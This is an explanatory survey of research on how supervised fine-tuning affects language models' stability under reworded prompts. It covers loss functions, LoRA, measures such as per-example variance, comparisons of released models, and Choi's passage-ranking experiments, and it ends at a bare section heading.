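# Supervised fine-tuning for robustness to rephrased prompts, and its side effects

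## How prompt-output training works and how stability under rephrasing is measured

A large language model takes a prompt, which is text from a user or a program, and responds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words often get different answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one remedy researchers have tried, continues training an existing model on examples that each pair a prompt with the output the model should give. To make answers stable, researchers often include several wordings of one request, all with the same output. Studies disagree about how well this works, in good part because they differ in what they count as a rephrasing and how they measure stability.

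### Training on prompts and targets

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to decide whether a passage answers a search query. One wording of the instruction reads: "Does the passage answer the query? Respond with 'Relevant' or 'Irrelevant'." A fixed wording like this, with slots for the query and the passage, is a template. Filling the slots with 10,000 query-passage pairs gives 10,000 prompts. The output paired with each prompt, here a single word, is its target.

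Training then raises the probability that the model gives to the target. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss, in its usual form. For a prompt x and a target made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the preceding target tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum includes only target tokens, so the model learns to answer the prompts rather than write them. After computing the loss on a small batch of examples, the training program moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is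 the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size, or learning rate.

A toy model with three weights can illustrate one training step. The model turns each prompt into three numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the products to get a score s. The probability of "Relevant" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Wording A of a request becomes (1, 1, 0), where the first number represents the meaning shared by every wording and the second represents what is specific to wording A. All weights start at zero, so the score is 0, the probability of "Relevant" is 0.5 and, if "Relevant" is the target, the loss is 0.693. The gradient is the prompt's three numbers multiplied by (0.5 − 1), or (−0.5, −0.5, 0). With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The score for wording A is now 1, the probability of "Relevant" rises to 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313. Real training works the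 same way, but with billions of weights and far smaller steps. Choi used a learning rate of 0.00002 and went through the training set three times.

Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common alternative, trains far fewer parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are two thin matrices and only they are trainable. The width of the thin side is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains nearly 16.8 million. LoRA usually performs slightly worse. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two methods on four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons of loss on unseen examples, but LoRA recovered a median 98%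 of the improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA keeps a model closer to its original behaviour and reduces forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

The robustness studies differ in whether they use LoRA, which matters when interpreting their results. Choi used it throughout. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, used it for their two 8-billion-parameter models but not for their two small ones, so differences between the large and small models in their results may be partly due to the training method.

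### From several wordings to one answer

The toy model also shows why training several wordings on one target should help. Suppose wording B of the same request is represented as (1, 0, 1), where the third entry is peculiar to B. The training step on wording A has already raised B's probability of "Relevant" from 0.5 to 0.622, because the two wordings share the first weight. A second step, on B with the same target, brings the weights to about (0.88, 0.50, 0.38). The probability of "Relevant" is then 0.80 for wording A and 0.78 for wording B. Further steps push both probabilities towards 1, and the total loss can approach zero only if both approach 1. The outputs for A and B converge because both wordings are trained towards the same target, although the loss never compares them directly.

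Now take a wording C that never occurs in training. It shares the first number with A and B and also has a feature of its own, whose weight is untrained. After the two steps, its probability of "Relevant" is 0.71, and all of the gain over 0.5 comes from the shared first weight. The method assumes that the model represents an unseen wording largely through what it has in common with the training wordings. If wordings had nothing in common inside the model, C would stay at 0.5 however long the model trained on A and B. The reason to use many varied wordings is that every example changes the shared weight, while a weight specific to one wording changes only when that wording appears.

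It is uncertain how far real models meet this assumption. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the distance between a model's internal states for two prompts with the same meaning. They started from an approximate bound, under which the difference in the next token's log probability is at most that distance times the size of the gradient at that point. In a small image classifier trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of the layers. In the language models, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from layer to layer, rising from near zero to about 70 in Llama 3.2-3B. Liu and Chu conclude that these models can only learn each training sample individually, with no guarantee that they fit equivalent prompts equally well.

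That conclusion seems stronger than the measurement supports, because outputs can differ little even when the upper bound on their difference is loose. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's internal states to unit length before comparing them, but not the language models', so some of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. But in a causal test, sensitivity fell when they forced the two internal states to match at a chosen layer. All their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and several were years old. The finding is still a reason to test transfer on wordings that did not occur in training, rather than assume it.

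Some "held-out" tests are harder than others, so a method could pass an easier one and fail a harder one. Choi trained on one task and tested on the same task with ten new wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others from tasks left out of training, which is harder because both the task and the wordings were new.

The argument also holds only if the targets are the same, which is not always the case. One template for a multiple-choice question may require the letter of the answer, while another requires its text. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on the same line of work, therefore sorts each dataset's templates into groups that require identical outputs. It uses only the largest group for the training methods that compare wordings directly.

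### Rewording, reformatting and adding cues

A rephrasing changes the wording or format of a request but not its meaning or correct answer. Papers on "robustness" may study changes in wording, changes in format, or cues, which are additions to the prompt rather than rephrasings.

A change of wording keeps the meaning of the request the same. For example, Choi's shortest test instruction is the two-sentence question above, and another describes the same decision in a full paragraph.

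A change of format alters the layout of the prompt or the form of the answer. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, varied details as small as the spaces and punctuation between the parts of a prompt. According to Sadrieh's thesis, they found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats that mean the same to a human reader. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each multiple-choice question as a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. These versions test the same fact but differ somewhat in difficulty. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false statement and almost never on an open question, so some of the differences between such formats would remain even in a model unaffected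 by presentation.

A cue is text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I think it is B". Resistance to cues needs a different measurement, because the worry is that answers move towards whatever the cue names. The kind of cue also matters more than its wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put several kinds of pressure on models that handle both images and text, and worded each kind in several ways. The spread between kinds was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind.

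Results for one type of prompt change only partly carry over to others. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied several types of meaning-preserving change to six multiple-choice tests and recorded how far accuracy fell in the worst case for each type. Padding the prompt with characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model by 16.5 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by 0.6. For GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, padding lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points and paraphrasing by 5.7. Typing errors and other damage to individual words lowered every model's accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions more uniform and so easier. The small drops from paraphrasing are therefore weak evidence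 about the effect of the ways people actually vary their questions, but the use of GPT-4o does not easily explain the contrast between the two models.

In an experiment by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, training on paraphrases in one question format did not make the knowledge available in other formats. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions alone, with three paraphrases of each. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but the share of questions it could answer in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. When they included all four formats in the training data, that share rose to 19.6%. This second run used about twice as much data, but two mixed-format runs of the same size as the multiple-choice run still reached 17.0% and 17.8%. Similarly, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), training against one cue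 reduced the following of that cue more than that of five others.

Many test sets vary both wording and format, which makes comparison harder. For example, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve templates for each test, which differ both in phrasing and in whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers.

### Measures of stability

The simplest measures compare a model's overall test scores across wordings. Choi defines instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of a single model's task score across different wordings of one instruction. The best-to-worst spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of those scores. Before any fine-tuning, Choi's smallest model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, depending on which of ten wordings it received. The spread was 0.275 and the instruction sensitivity was 0.09. The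 spread is easy to understand and reflects the worst case among the wordings tested, but it can widen and never narrow as more wordings are added, so a spread from ten wordings is not comparable with one from a hundred.

Both measures average over questions before they compare wordings, and the averaging can hide a great deal. Take four questions and three wordings, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

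| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Wording B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Wording C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance across wordings | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | |

Every wording scores 50%, so instruction sensitivity and the best-to-worst spread are both zero, even though the result on every question depends on the wording.

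Per-example variance, which Sadrieh's thesis calls local variance, reverses the order of the calculation. It takes one question, computes the variance of its scores across the wordings, and only then averages over questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the variance of a question is q(1 − q), where q is the share of wordings under which the model gets it right. Question 1 has q = 2/3 and a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Question 2 has q = 1/3 and the same variance, and the average over all four is 2/9, close to the maximum of 1/4. (Sadrieh divides by the number of wordings. Choi's standard deviation is the sample version, which divides by one less, and the two conventions differ noticeably when there are few wordings.)

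The thesis links the two views through the spread. The average of the best-to-worst gaps for each question is never smaller than the best-to-worst gap between whole-test scores. In the table, the average per-question gap is 1 and the whole-test gap is 0. The difference between them is the part of the instability that no ranking of wordings can explain, because the best wording depends on the question.

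Romanou and colleagues use the same idea to split the variance of individual results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other comes from the model answering the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. The twelve results in the table have a total variance of 1/4, of which 1/36 comes from the questions and 8/36 from the wording, so wording accounts for eight-ninths of the variance. On real tests, the wording part also includes any randomness in how the model generates its answers, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. They therefore treat their figure for wording as an upper limit.

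A milder version of the pattern in the table occurs in practice. Hua and colleagues found that Gemma-2's accuracy on a test of school science questions had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across twelve templates. When human annotators checked its answers to 50 of the questions, 86% of the questions were either answered correctly under all twelve templates or incorrectly under all twelve. Over six tests and two models, the share of questions unaffected by the template was 73%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it was 52%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. The criterion is strict, since one deviating answer in twelve is enough to fail it, but someone who asks a question once, in one wording, has more reason to care about the remaining 27% than about the stable average.

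The scoring method can itself create instability. Hua and colleagues got the standard deviation of 0.005 by having a second language model judge whether each answer was correct. When they instead compared the probabilities that Gemma-2 gave to the answer options, the standard deviation on the same test was 0.28. Choi also found a task on which fine-tuning made a model more sensitive according to one scoring method but not another. The reliability of a before-and-after comparison therefore depends on the scoring method, even when the same method is used both times.

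None of these measures shows whether the answers are right. A model that gets every question wrong under every wording has an instruction sensitivity, spread and per-example variance of zero, so it counts as perfectly stable. Any hard test has a milder form of this problem. Adding four questions that the model always gets wrong to the table would lower the average per-example variance from 2/9 to 1/9, even though the model's answers to the first four would be unchanged.

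Sadrieh's thesis deals with this by averaging only over solvable questions, those that the model answers correctly under at least one wording. This excludes the four questions that the model never answers correctly, and the average returns to 2/9. Liu, Zheng and colleagues do something similar for formats by dividing the share of questions that a model solves in all four formats by the share that it solves in at least one. However, the set of solvable questions changes with the model, which complicates comparisons before and after training. If a question went wrong under all three wordings before fine-tuning and goes right under one of them afterwards, it enters the average with a variance of 2/9, so measured stability may get worse even though the model has improved.

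Restricting the measure to solvable questions also doesn't catch every model that is stable only because it ignores the question. A model that answers "Irrelevant" to every prompt scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages. Half the questions count as solvable, and the model answers each of them correctly under every wording, so its variance is zero with or without the restriction. Changes among wrong answers also go undetected. If the correct answer is A, a model that picks B under one wording and C under another scores 0 both times. A fall in any of these measures after fine-tuning means little without checking accuracy and the answers themselves.

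## Comparisons of released models under different wordings

The easiest way to study sensitivity to wording is to ask a finished model the same thing in several ways and compare the results. These studies require no training, so they cover far more models than the fine-tuning experiments do. Two of the best known seem to disagree about whether SFT helps.

### Seen and unseen wordings

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested instruction-tuned models, which have undergone SFT on a large collection of tasks with written instructions. They had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for over 80 tasks. They compared each model's accuracy under the new instructions with its accuracy under instructions from its own training collection. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and 14 tasks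 from BIG-bench Lite, a more varied collection.

All five models in the main comparison did worse with the new instructions, by 2.2 to 5.6 points overall. Sun and colleagues write that the average loss was over five points, but the five figures average 3.8. The losses varied widely by task. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points and one gained slightly, while on tasks with several categories to choose from, Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Scores also varied more across new instructions than across familiar ones, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 2.1 points respectively for Flan-T5-11B.

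On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5-11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction called for the same form of answer, so the model may have used the familiar wording mainly to infer that form. The performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and a worked example in the prompt narrowed it only slightly.

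However, the new instructions were also more specific than the general training instructions, because students wrote them for particular tasks, and some may have been harder to follow. A cleaner test would compare two models trained on different collections, using wordings that are familiar to one and new to the other.

Sun and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a short run of extra vectors placed before the instruction. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase about 1,000 training instructions for each model. The loss was L = L_CE + 0.8 L_KL, where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy and L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities under the original instruction and under the paraphrase, which is zero when they match. Unlike ordinary SFT, this loss compares wordings directly. On BIG-bench Lite, Alpaca-7B's accuracy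 with new instructions rose from 42.9% to 46.6%, and the gap between its accuracy with familiar and new instructions fell from 4.7 points to 1.3. Flan-T5-3B gained 1.8 points with new instructions. Without the L_KL term, the soft prompt had almost no effect.

Ordinary SFT of all the weights on the same paraphrases lowered Flan-T5-3B's average accuracy by 8.0 points on MMLU and 8.7 on BIG-bench Lite, and Alpaca-7B's by 1.1 and 2.0. This is weak evidence against SFT on paraphrases in general, because Sun and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0005, which is 25 times Choi's and may suit training a few added vectors better than training a whole model.

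### Tuned and untuned models

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset. Across three wordings of the MMLU instruction, the gap between the best and worst scores was 1.6 points for the original model and 0.2 to 1.1 points for the tuned models. The original scored only 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that mostly guesses tends to score about the same under any wording, so the comparison probably understates how much tuning reduced the gap.

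The results were less clear on ParaRel, a set of factual statements to complete that includes paraphrases such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The original model's consistency across paraphrases was 81.9%, and the tuned models' ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%. Six of the ten tuned models improved by more than 1.4 points, the largest difference that Fierro and colleagues treat as noise.

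In all ten tuned models, the final-layer internal states for ParaRel paraphrases were more clearly distinct from those for unrelated sentences than in the original model. This gives some support to the assumption that a model represents different wordings through what they share. It does not contradict Liu and Chu's finding that equivalent prompts move apart from layer to layer, because unrelated prompts may move apart faster.

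Fierro and colleagues gave the original model different prompts from the tuned models because an untuned model does not follow instructions, so some of the difference in results may come from the prompts. *Mind the instructions* (2023) used a common set of 15 templates and similarly found that consistency was higher in instruction-tuned models and rose with size. Those templates come from P3, a public collection used to train some models, so a few of the models tested may have been trained on them.

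Both findings can hold. Suppose an untuned model scores 30% under one wording and 38% under another, and after SFT that includes only the second wording, it scores 56% and 60%. The gap has halved, as in the changes Fierro and colleagues measured, but the model still scores four points higher with the wording it trained on, as in the gaps Sun and colleagues measured. Sun and colleagues tested no untuned models, and Fierro and colleagues did not sort wordings by whether they had occurred in training. The toy model also improved on the unseen wording C after training on A and B, but by less than it improved on A and B.

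### The largest reported spreads

The most quoted figures on prompt sensitivity come from older models, and many of them are extremes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* reports a 76-point gap for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median spread across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the largest spread was 56 points and the median was 6.4. Large spreads remained in bigger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

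*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by an average of 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%. Wording also changed how the models ranked. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Some of the largest reversals may be due to chance, because each instruction was tried on only 100 examples, which gives a standard error of up to five points, and the extremes were picked from around 200 instructions per task. But the instructions made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically written paraphrases.

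Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, reworded whole user requests rather than task instructions. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had GPT-4 judge how often a model's response beat a reference response, also from GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.9% with the best wording and 9.4% with the worst. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst from the original and its ten paraphrases separately for each request and then averaged, so neither figure is the win rate for a single style of wording.

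Picking extremes this way also makes noise look like sensitivity to wording. If a model had a 30% chance of winning any comparison, whatever the wording, its chance of at least one win in eleven tries would be 1 − 0.7¹¹, or 98%. Its "best" win rate would therefore be 98% and its "worst" close to zero. The actual scores were graded rather than all-or-nothing, which reduces this effect, but the 45-point gap is still an upper limit on the effect of wording. The worst wordings also differed between models, so there was no common list of bad phrasings for users to avoid.

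### The scoring objection

Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks and compared rigid scoring with another language model's judgments. The seven models were newer than those in the studies above.

Rigid scoring can go wrong in two ways. A program that searches for an exact string marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently. A program that ranks the answer options by probability uses only the model's probabilities for the text immediately after the prompt. If a template leads the model to open with an explanation, the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point may be a poor guide to its eventual answer.

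The scoring method affected the ranking of models as well as their scores. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings from different templates agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, agreement was 0.30 with probability ranking and 0.92 with a judge model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's (0.959 against 0.965). This suggests that the problem is poor matching of answers, and that a judge model is only one way to fix it.

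*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that multiple-choice scores depend on how the answer options are phrased, even in open models with up to 120 billion parameters. This adds to the case against probability scoring.

Judge models are also sensitive to how their prompts are worded, which is the subject of *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). This is probably a small problem for Hua and colleagues. They used the same judging prompt throughout each benchmark, so a badly worded one would tend to affect all twelve templates alike. Human annotators also largely agreed with the judge.

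The objection weakens several earlier results. Sun and colleagues ranked options by probability, as did most of the work behind the 76-point figure, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on the BIG-bench tasks. Nobody has rescored those experiments with a judge, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain. Alpaca's collapse on category tasks looks especially doubtful. But rigid matching cannot explain the results of Cao and colleagues, because they already used a judge.

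### Stable averages and unstable answers

The objection does not rule out sensitivity to wording on individual questions, because human graders found that the models Hua and colleagues tested answered 27% of questions correctly under only some templates.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, give the most careful measurements. They tested 13 models on free-form questions, paraphrased the questions themselves rather than the instructions, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. On the two factual tests, a label counted only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. The models always chose their most likely next token, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers. These are the results for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

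| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Majority result differs from original | Any two wordings differ in result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

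The averages move little because gains and losses cancel out. The clearest case is the small model Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues scored both its answer to the original wording and its majority answer across wordings. Accuracy was the same for both, but on 23% of questions one was right and the other wrong.

Some conflicts are between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual tests score declining to answer as a separate result. Qwen 3 1.7B got only 1.1% of SimpleQA questions right, but its results conflicted on 47% of them, so nearly all of those conflicts must be of this kind.

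Faulty paraphrases also explain some of the changes in results, at least for strong models. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning in 92.4% of cases. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's majority result differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's share halved. The smallest Qwen 3 model's share stayed at about 18%. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, as were those that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor longer reasoning eliminated the differences.

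Rewording also changes models' answers to medical questions, where a change can matter more. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 multiple-choice questions and kept 1,761 rewordings that a clinician accepted. They tested 16 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, a rewording changed the answer 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and test. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Recasting the final question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones had the largest effect, while expanding abbreviations had little.

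Alkaeed and colleagues ranked options by probability, but they kept the options and the answer cue the same throughout, which makes the artefact that Hua and colleagues describe less likely. Compression is a bigger concern, because the main tests used models with weights rounded to 4 bits. On one of the two tests, the compressed Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed in correctness on 20.2% of questions, compared with 12.1% for the full-precision model.

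Models that read medical images also change their answers when questions are reworded. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four pathology systems but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 19.3% of questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.8%. Those figures overstate the usual rate because they come from the 500 questions on which models in general changed their answers most. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun et al., 2026) reports that eight models drew different conclusions from the same clinical evidence depending on whether patients framed a question positively or negatively. However, a leading question is closer to a cue than to a rephrasing, so this result belongs with the work on cues.

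Some recent tests found no effect of rewording on models' average choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The overall rate of each kind of choice did not shift reliably across 262 paraphrased prompts, but this does not show how many individual choices changed.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen-plus 12,000 requests in eleven versions each and found that requests with higher average scores had much less variation between versions. They call this a scaling law. It does not establish that better models or better prompts are automatically steadier, because scores are capped at 100 and a single bad result both lowers the average and increases the variation. If ten versions score 95 and the eleventh scores 40 instead of 95, the average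 falls from 95 to 90 and the standard deviation rises from zero to about 16. Also, not all the versions were rephrasings, since some added typing errors, ambiguity or irrelevant background.

### Differences besides fine-tuning

Released models differ in their size, pretraining data, SFT data and any reinforcement learning that followed. If one company's model is less affected by rewording than another's, any of these differences could be the reason. For proprietary models, outsiders also don't know which wordings occurred in training, so they cannot repeat the comparison that Sun and colleagues made.

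Comparing a tuned model with its untuned or general-purpose counterpart only partly isolates the effect of tuning. Alkaeed and colleagues paired medical models with general ones of the same family and similar size, and found that most differences in stability were not statistically significant. Medical SFT may still have an effect, because each developer used different data and methods, and gains in one pair could offset losses in another. Fierro and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because all ten models share a single starting point. The version tuned on the Unnatural Instructions dataset was the most consistent on ParaRel and the version tuned on OpenAssistant conversations was the least consistent, but those datasets differ in their topics, their style and how the examples were written, as well as in the variety of wordings.

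## Before-and-after experiments with a single training instruction

Testing one model before and after fine-tuning avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between released models. The simplest such experiment is to fine-tune a model on one fixed instruction and then test it on other wordings. Some researchers report that this training makes models steadier across wordings, while others report that it ties them to the training prompt.

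### Sensitivity before and after training

For the passage-relevance task, Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 10,000 training pairs came from MS MARCO, a public collection of queries and passages. Each of 5,000 queries was paired with one relevant passage and with one that a keyword search had returned but annotators had not marked as relevant. Choi ran every experiment with three random seeds, which varied LoRA's starting values and the order of the examples. All the models had already gone through general instruction tuning, so "before" means before training on this task.

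Each run used a single training instruction, either short or detailed. In the short one, the task is to decide whether the passage answers the query. The detailed one adds a strict definition of relevance, under which a passage that merely touches on the topic is irrelevant. GPT-5.5 drafted the ten held-out test wordings, and Choi screened them by hand.

The model had to rank 100 candidate passages for each query. Its score for a passage was log p(Relevant) − log p(Irrelevant), so it did not have to write an answer. Choi measured the rankings with nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant passages in the top ten and divides the total by the best one possible. A passage in third place earns half as much as it would in first. The table gives the instruction sensitivity, with the mean nDCG@10 in brackets for the Qwen3 models:

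| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 (0.37) | 0.0265 (0.52) | 0.0299 (0.50) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 (0.64) | 0.0143 (0.72) | 0.0152 (0.71) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 (0.71) | 0.0086 (0.74) | 0.0189 (0.73) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

For the two smaller Qwen3 models, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%, mainly because scores under the worst wordings rose closer to those under the best. With the short training instruction, the 1.7B model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.48 under its worst wording and from 0.48 to 0.54 under its best. Its rankings improved under all ten wordings, so it did not become stable by ignoring the question. Ordinary SFT can therefore make a model much less sensitive to wording even when the training data contain no rephrasings.

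However, the test was fairly mild, because all ten wordings described the same decision and required an answer from the same two labels. None drastically changed the layout or added distracting text.

### The uncertain result at 8 billion parameters

The 8B model was already quite stable. Its sensitivity fell after training on the short instruction and rose after training on the detailed one, but both changes were small enough that the choice of test queries could explain them.

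Choi checked this with a paired bootstrap. A program drew a new set of test queries at random from the original set, with some queries repeated and others left out, and recalculated the results. Choi repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap is paired because each draw used the same queries for every model and wording.

The change was −0.0039 for the short instruction (range −0.0151 to +0.0032) and +0.0063 for the detailed instruction (range −0.0073 to +0.0166). Both ranges include zero, so neither change is reliable by itself. But the two changes differed by 0.0103, and the range for that difference (0.0021 to 0.0173) excludes zero.

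This is possible because both changes start from the same baseline. Let S₀ be the sensitivity before training, and S₁ and S₂ the sensitivities after training on the short and detailed instructions. The changes are S₁ − S₀ and S₂ − S₀, and the second minus the first is S₂ − S₁, so uncertainty about S₀ cancels out. If one draw of queries gave an S₀ of 0.0180 instead of 0.0126 but the same S₁ and S₂, the changes would be −0.0094 and +0.0009. The apparent rise would almost disappear, but the difference between the two changes would still be 0.0103. Testing both fine-tuned models on the same queries also helps because unusual queries tend to affect them in similar ways.

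The training instruction therefore seems to have affected how stable the 8B model became, and the difference had the same sign for all three seeds. It remains unclear whether SFT with either instruction made the model more or less stable than before. A third instruction, intermediate in detail, gave almost the same difference when compared with the short one (0.0106).

The bootstrap does not account for the choice of test wordings, and one of the ten had a large influence. After training on the detailed instruction, the 8B model's score under the shortest test wording fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while its scores under most of the others rose. Without the shortest wording, the sensitivity calculated from Choi's seed-averaged scores is 0.0130 before training and 0.0131 after training on the detailed instruction, so the apparent rise disappears. After training on the short instruction it is 0.0072,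 so the difference between the training instructions shrinks but remains.

The short instruction may also have had an advantage in this test. It contains the phrase "decide whether the passage answers the query", which also appears in one of the test wordings. The other two training instructions ask whether the passage is relevant and then define relevance. Choi notes that length and strictness changed together, so the experiment cannot show which property of an instruction matters.

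Gemma-2-9B gave a similar but weaker result. With all three seeds, the short instruction left it more stable than the detailed one, but the bootstrap range for the difference included zero. Mistral-7B showed no such pattern, and its sensitivity fell by only 5% or 11%. It had started out less stable than Qwen3 8B, so a lack of instability to remove does not fully explain the small effect on larger models. Choi used the same training settings for every model, which may have suited some better than others.

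### Product search and the effect of scoring

Choi also trained Qwen3 8B to decide whether a product matches a shopping query, using 20,000 query-product pairs. Each run used one of two training instructions, both taken from the ten test wordings, so each model's test included the wording it had trained on. Choi scored the answers in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote an answer and a program read the label from it. In forced choice, the program took whichever label the model gave the higher probability.

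| Sensitivity of accuracy | Before | After, first instruction | After, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation, all ten wordings | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice, all ten wordings | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |
| Free generation, eight held-out wordings | 0.0129 | 0.0068 | 0.0137 |
| Forced choice, eight held-out wordings | 0.0138 | 0.0059 | 0.0097 |

Across all ten wordings, sensitivity rose after SFT with free generation but not with forced choice. Average accuracy was nearly the same with both methods, at about 66% before training and 67% after. Badly formatted answers cannot explain the disagreement, because 99.8% of the free answers contained a valid label. Choi concludes that sensitivity estimates from different scoring methods are not interchangeable, which fits the objection by Hua and colleagues. The differences are small, though, and Choi gives no bootstrap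 ranges for this test.

The last two rows of the table are recalculated from Choi's average accuracy for each wording, leaving out both training instructions. Averaging over seeds removes some random variation from the results after training, so these rows somewhat exaggerate the falls. They suggest that much of the apparent rise came from the model doing especially well with its training instruction. With free generation, training on the first instruction raised accuracy under that wording by 5.5 points and under the other nine by an average of 1.1. The same training also brought scores under the eight held-out wordings closer together.

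### Prompt overfitting

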